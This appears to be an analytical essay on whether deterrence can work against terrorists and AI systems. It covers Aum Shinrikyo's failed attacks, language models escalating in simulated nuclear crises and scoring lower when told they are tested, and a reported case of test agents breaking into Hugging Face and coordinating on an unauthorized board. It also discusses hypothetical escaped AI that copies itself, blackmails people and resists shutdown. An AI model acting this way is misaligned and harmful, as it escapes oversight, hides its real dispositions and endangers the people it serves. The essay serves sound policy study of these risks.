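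The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagined that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials such as glass and metal, plus a source of electricity. In any large population a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use it even if they suffered greatly for it. He hypothesized that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in basic ways, such as by getting much better at preventing crimes. In the formula, the residual keeps p above zero while technology raises N. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe call the result "virtually certain" once a tool of mass destruction is easy enough to use.

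The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but they often do not. A month after the Tokyo attack, somebody unconnected with Aum apparently imitated it by releasing gas around Yokohama station, sending more than 500 people to hospital. Suppose a million actors never attack in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each has a chance of ten in a million. The average is still one attack a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year falls from 63 to 10 percent, and each bad year has about ten attacks.

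Plots that need several people are also less of a problem than the formula implies. A million people can form at most 100,000 separate teams of ten, and any member may back out or go to the police.

The assumption of equal access is weaker still. Aum had millions of dollars to spend on its weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. It produced an estimated 450 tonnes of a liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin. The liquid did not harm mice, and a member who fell into a tank nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. The sect also sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that mass-casualty biological attacks may be far harder than many had claimed. If only one in a hundred of the million actors could carry out an attack, the yearly chance of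 an attack falls from 63 to 1 percent.

Aum's failure is only slightly reassuring, because Bleek blames the group's own mistakes as much as the difficulty of the task. A failure in 1993 also cannot refute Bostrom's argument, which is about what future technology might make easy. His conclusion follows if access becomes both wide and easy, but we cannot use the formula to predict whether it will.

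### Prevention without deterrence

A government that cannot deter an attacker may still be able to stop him. A locked laboratory works even against someone who wants to die, has never heard the government's threats and expects nobody to identify him. Keohane and Zeckhauser list four kinds of measure that need no cooperation from the attacker:

- reducing the capacity a group already has, for example by destroying its camps or capturing its leaders
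- cutting off new money, weapons and recruits
- making particular attacks less likely to succeed, for example by screening luggage
- limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling medicines

They recommend occasional large operations against existing capacity, because mobilizing an army costs almost as much for a small operation as for a large one. Efforts to cut off money and recruits should be continuous but limited, because the first large transfers are cheap to intercept but the last small ones are very expensive.

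Such measures can offset the risk from a large number of actors. If controls stopped 90 percent of attempts, the yearly chance that at least one of a million actors carries out a successful attack would fall from 63 to about 10 percent. Limiting the damage from an attack would save lives but leave this chance unchanged. In 2001, about 10,000 people who might have inhaled anthrax took antibiotics as a precaution.

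Controls on materials may have contributed to Aum's failure. The sect decided not to order bacteria from established collections, presumably because an order could have led the police to the sect after an attack. It dug *C. botulinum* out of the soil instead and probably never obtained a strain that produced the toxin. Fear of identification seems to have kept the sect away from the best materials, though it did not stop the attacks. This fits Trager and Zagorcheva's point that threats work best at the early stages.

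Prevention has its own weaknesses. Attackers can switch to easier targets, as al-Qaida did in 1998 when it bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which were less protected than those in the Middle East. Watching a million people closely enough to find the dangerous few would also require surveillance that most democracies would find intolerable.

But defence against small groups avoids the problem that led the superpowers to sign the ABM Treaty, because a store of antibiotics does not weaken any country's ability to retaliate. Research on defences is riskier, because scientists need live germs to test vaccines. If the Justice Department was right, the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a laboratory that was working on protection against it.

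## Which conditions are missing with AI systems

A government that uses an AI system as a weapon or an adviser still has cities, an army and leaders who want to live. Deterrence can work on it much as it worked on the Soviet Union, even if AI helps it hunt submarines or interpret missile warnings. The main new difficulty is that the government could blame the AI system for an attack. If the system shuts down a rival's power grid, for example, the government could claim to have lost control of it, and the rival may not be able to tell whether this is true. The rival could announce in advance that it will hold the government responsible either way. That would give every government a reason to control its AI systems, but it might also lead to retaliation for an accident.

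An AI system outside anyone's control would be very different from a Cold War adversary, because no government would answer for it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine one that copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money and blackmails its opponents. No known system has done all this, so the case for or against deterring one rests mostly on argument.

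Governments might also try to deter each other from building dangerous AI. That would be a contest between ordinary states over a new technology.

### What could anyone threaten?

Unlike a city, an AI model has no fixed location, because it is a file that can run on many machines. If investigators had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of 100 copies, their chance of finding all of them would be about 0.6 percent. A surviving copy could make more copies, which a surviving submarine cannot do. An escaped system might therefore be as hard to destroy as a secure nuclear force.

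A copy of an AI system does nothing until a computer runs it. The most capable models need large numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to detect undeclared data centres easily. Governments might therefore be able to take away most of a system's computing power without finding every copy. Computing power is the closest thing such a system has to a hostage, but it is a weaker hostage than a city, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it and a system could spread its work over many rented machines.

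Shutting down data centres would also hurt the people who did it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that economies may come to depend on AI as they now depend on power grids, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. A threat to close one company's data centre is believable, but a threat to close all data centres is much less so, for the same reason that many people doubted the United States would risk New York to defend Paris. Meanwhile, the AI system could threaten human cities, whose locations are known.

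### Would an AI system try to survive?

An AI system could have something to lose even if it feels nothing. Having a goal means only that its behaviour tends to bring about some result. Many researchers argue that almost any goal would give a system a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not pursue the goal afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the related concern that systems whose goals conflict with human values may seek power and resources because these are useful for most goals.

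Others point out that an AI system's goal need not require that a particular copy survives, or that any copy does. A system built to finish one task might have no reason to keep running afterwards, and one that needs only some copy to survive might sacrifice a thousand others.

On both views, survival would matter to the system only as a means to something else. Most human leaders want to live for its own sake, so the fear of death restrains them whatever else they want. An AI system might accept a high risk of deletion if attacking gave it a better chance of reaching its goal.

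### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several recent studies have had language models make decisions in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026), the King's College London study mentioned earlier, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. (Kenneth Payne is not the American strategist Payne quoted earlier.) Each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

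At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Players backed down after only 25 percent of their opponents' nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Deadlines also mattered a great deal, as GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

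These results are weak evidence about deterrence between real states, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models also had nothing to lose outside the game.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

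Part of the gap between 2 and 95 percent arises because the first figure is a rate per decision and the second is a rate per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. Differences in design, such as the reward for escalation, probably explain much of the rest.

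The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each crisis question to a model five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea but 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

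Even the language of the prompt can change a model's decision to launch. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether to attack an opponent without nuclear weapons. In the scenario where the attacker was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs in every language. The experiment did not test deterrence, because the opponent could not retaliate.

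Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average score from about 21 to 7, and every model's score fell.

To deter an adversary, a government has to estimate what that adversary values. These experiments cannot show what an AI system values, because the models were playing assigned roles and their choices shifted with the language, the deadline or the mention of a test. Chupilkin cautions that such results cannot reveal intentions or stable preferences. This applies to reassuring results too, since a model that shows restraint in a test may not show it elsewhere.

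### Finding out which system attacked

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that attribution would be slow. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

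OpenAI took this long even though it owned the agents and had the records of what they did. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behaviour to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. A victim without those records would have had a harder task. Investigators can often trace a cyberattack to a particular computer, but they may still not know who or what was using it.

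Notice of the second incident took longer to arrive. In June, an AI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not receive notice until September.

Independent evidence about the Hugging Face attack is limited. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, coordinating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so most public information about the delay in attribution comes from the company.

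Attribution was slow in these incidents, but they aren't evidence that deterrence failed, because there is no sign that anyone had tried to deter the agents. Fortune reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the problem in their test.

Threats could still have influenced OpenAI. A company that tests powerful systems has money, customers and a reputation to lose, so fines and lawsuits can make it more careful. Trager and Zagorcheva made a similar argument about people who finance terrorism. But once a system has escaped, punishing its developer no longer affects what the system does.

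### Promises between people and machines

Communication should be the easiest condition to meet, since language models can already read and write. Giving each side reason to believe the other would be harder.

Suppose reaching its goal is worth 100 to an AI system. If it holds back, its developers will probably change or replace it, so it has only a 10 percent chance of reaching the goal. If it attacks, it has a 15 percent chance and will be deleted if it fails. Holding back is therefore worth 10 and attacking is worth 15, so it attacks even though it will probably fail. Threatening to delete it does not deter it, because the value of 15 already includes the chance of deletion. Castro and Asahara were in a similar position, since both expected an attack whatever they did.

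Now suppose people could assure the system of a 50 percent chance of reaching its goal if it held back. Restraint would then be worth 50, and it would not attack. In this example, a believable promise prevents an attack that a harsher punishment would not. But a promise can work only if people can tolerate the system reaching its goal, so none would help if that goal required their destruction.

People would find such a promise hard to make. No court would enforce a contract with an AI system, and a company could change its policy or retrain the system the next day. Developers also routinely test their systems with invented situations, so a system might be unable to tell a real offer from a test.

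A promise by an AI system would be no easier to trust. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Developers have more access to a model than American negotiators ever had to a Soviet leader's mind, because they can examine every number in it, but they cannot yet reliably read its goals from those numbers. A promise made by one copy of a model might not bind a modified copy. If copies with different goals acted separately, each would be another possible attacker in the many-actors calculation.

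In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and advanced AI systems could end up in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to disable each other. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Each side would then gain from many small trades and would lose those gains by attacking. These rights would give AI systems something to lose and give people a legal way to bind themselves.

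Critics worry that AI rights would weaken human control. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told *The Guardian* in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights could eventually prevent people from shutting them down. Another concern is that people could gradually hand over power to AI systems, even ones that behave as intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the catastrophic risks of AI. Systems that earned and invested their own money might speed up this transfer of power, and a hostile one could use its income to prepare an attack.

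Salib and Goldstein are right that assurances are missing, since threats alone give a cornered system no reason to hold back. But their remedy depends on people having something to trade and courts having the power to enforce the terms. It is therefore most promising for systems not much more powerful than the societies they trade with, which are also the ones people could most easily control by other means.

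### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between states over AI comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. It is supposed to work as follows:

1. A state considers a project that could give it lasting dominance, for example by letting AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.
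2. Its rivals would be at its mercy if the project succeeded, and in danger if the state lost control of what it built.
3. The rivals spy on the project and prepare to disable it. They could start with secret sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres. As a last resort, they could threaten other things the state values.
4. The state expects this and decides not to start.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

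MAIM works mainly by denial, because the rivals threaten to make the project fail. This makes it demanding when the prize is large. A state will go ahead if

(1 − m) × G > C + m × H

where

- m is the chance that rivals disable the project in time,
- G is what the state gains if the project succeeds,
- C is the cost of the project,
- H is any further harm that the rivals inflict when they disable it.

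Suppose G is 100 and C is 5. If the rivals only sabotage the project, H is zero, and they need more than a 95 percent chance of success to deter it. If they also inflict a loss of 50, a chance above 63 percent is enough. Harsher threats therefore deter more reliably, but they also make a wider war more likely if deterrence fails.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence stable. One problem is that a rival's progress in AI is hard to see from outside, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the software running inside it.

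Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to fill much of this gap, because they consider most AI companies easy to penetrate. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied with an agreement, without revealing its other secrets. This could ease the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

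A second objection is that red lines are harder to draw for AI. "No nuclear weapons" is an obvious limit, but AI research can move from human-led to fully automated in small steps. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that governments would have to draw the line early enough to leave rivals time to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect surveillance or perfectly clear red lines. Schelling's curved slope partly supports their argument, since people who do not know where they would slip may keep well back. But a government that believes it is still far from the line may be attacked by a rival that thinks the line has been crossed.

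The third objection is that sabotage could escalate to war between nuclear powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the risks of a race to build AI that matches the best human experts in every field. They think such a war is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use this AI to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by improving cyberattacks, so that governments need not resort to bombing. They also argue that rivals will act against a state that seeks dominance, whatever strategy anyone recommends.

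"Superintelligence Strategy" is probably right that states have a motive to attack their rivals' AI projects, but a shared motive to attack does not make a balance stable. In the 1950s, each superpower had reason to destroy the other's bombers on the ground, and the solution was to protect them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires data centres to stay vulnerable, as cities did under mutual assured destruction. But a data centre may also run the systems a state would use to defend itself or retaliate, in which case attacking it would be more like a first strike on weapons than an attack on a city.

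Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because it cannot discourage a government that does not know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training a model are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. For the same reason, a government might mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened, as the United States did after the second reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin.

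The United States and China now have a channel that might help with such mistakes. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Reuters reported. Like the Soviet-American accidents agreement of 1971, the channel could let one government warn the other that a system had escaped, or explain that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. But a government can share only what it knows, and OpenAI took a week to recognize its own agents.
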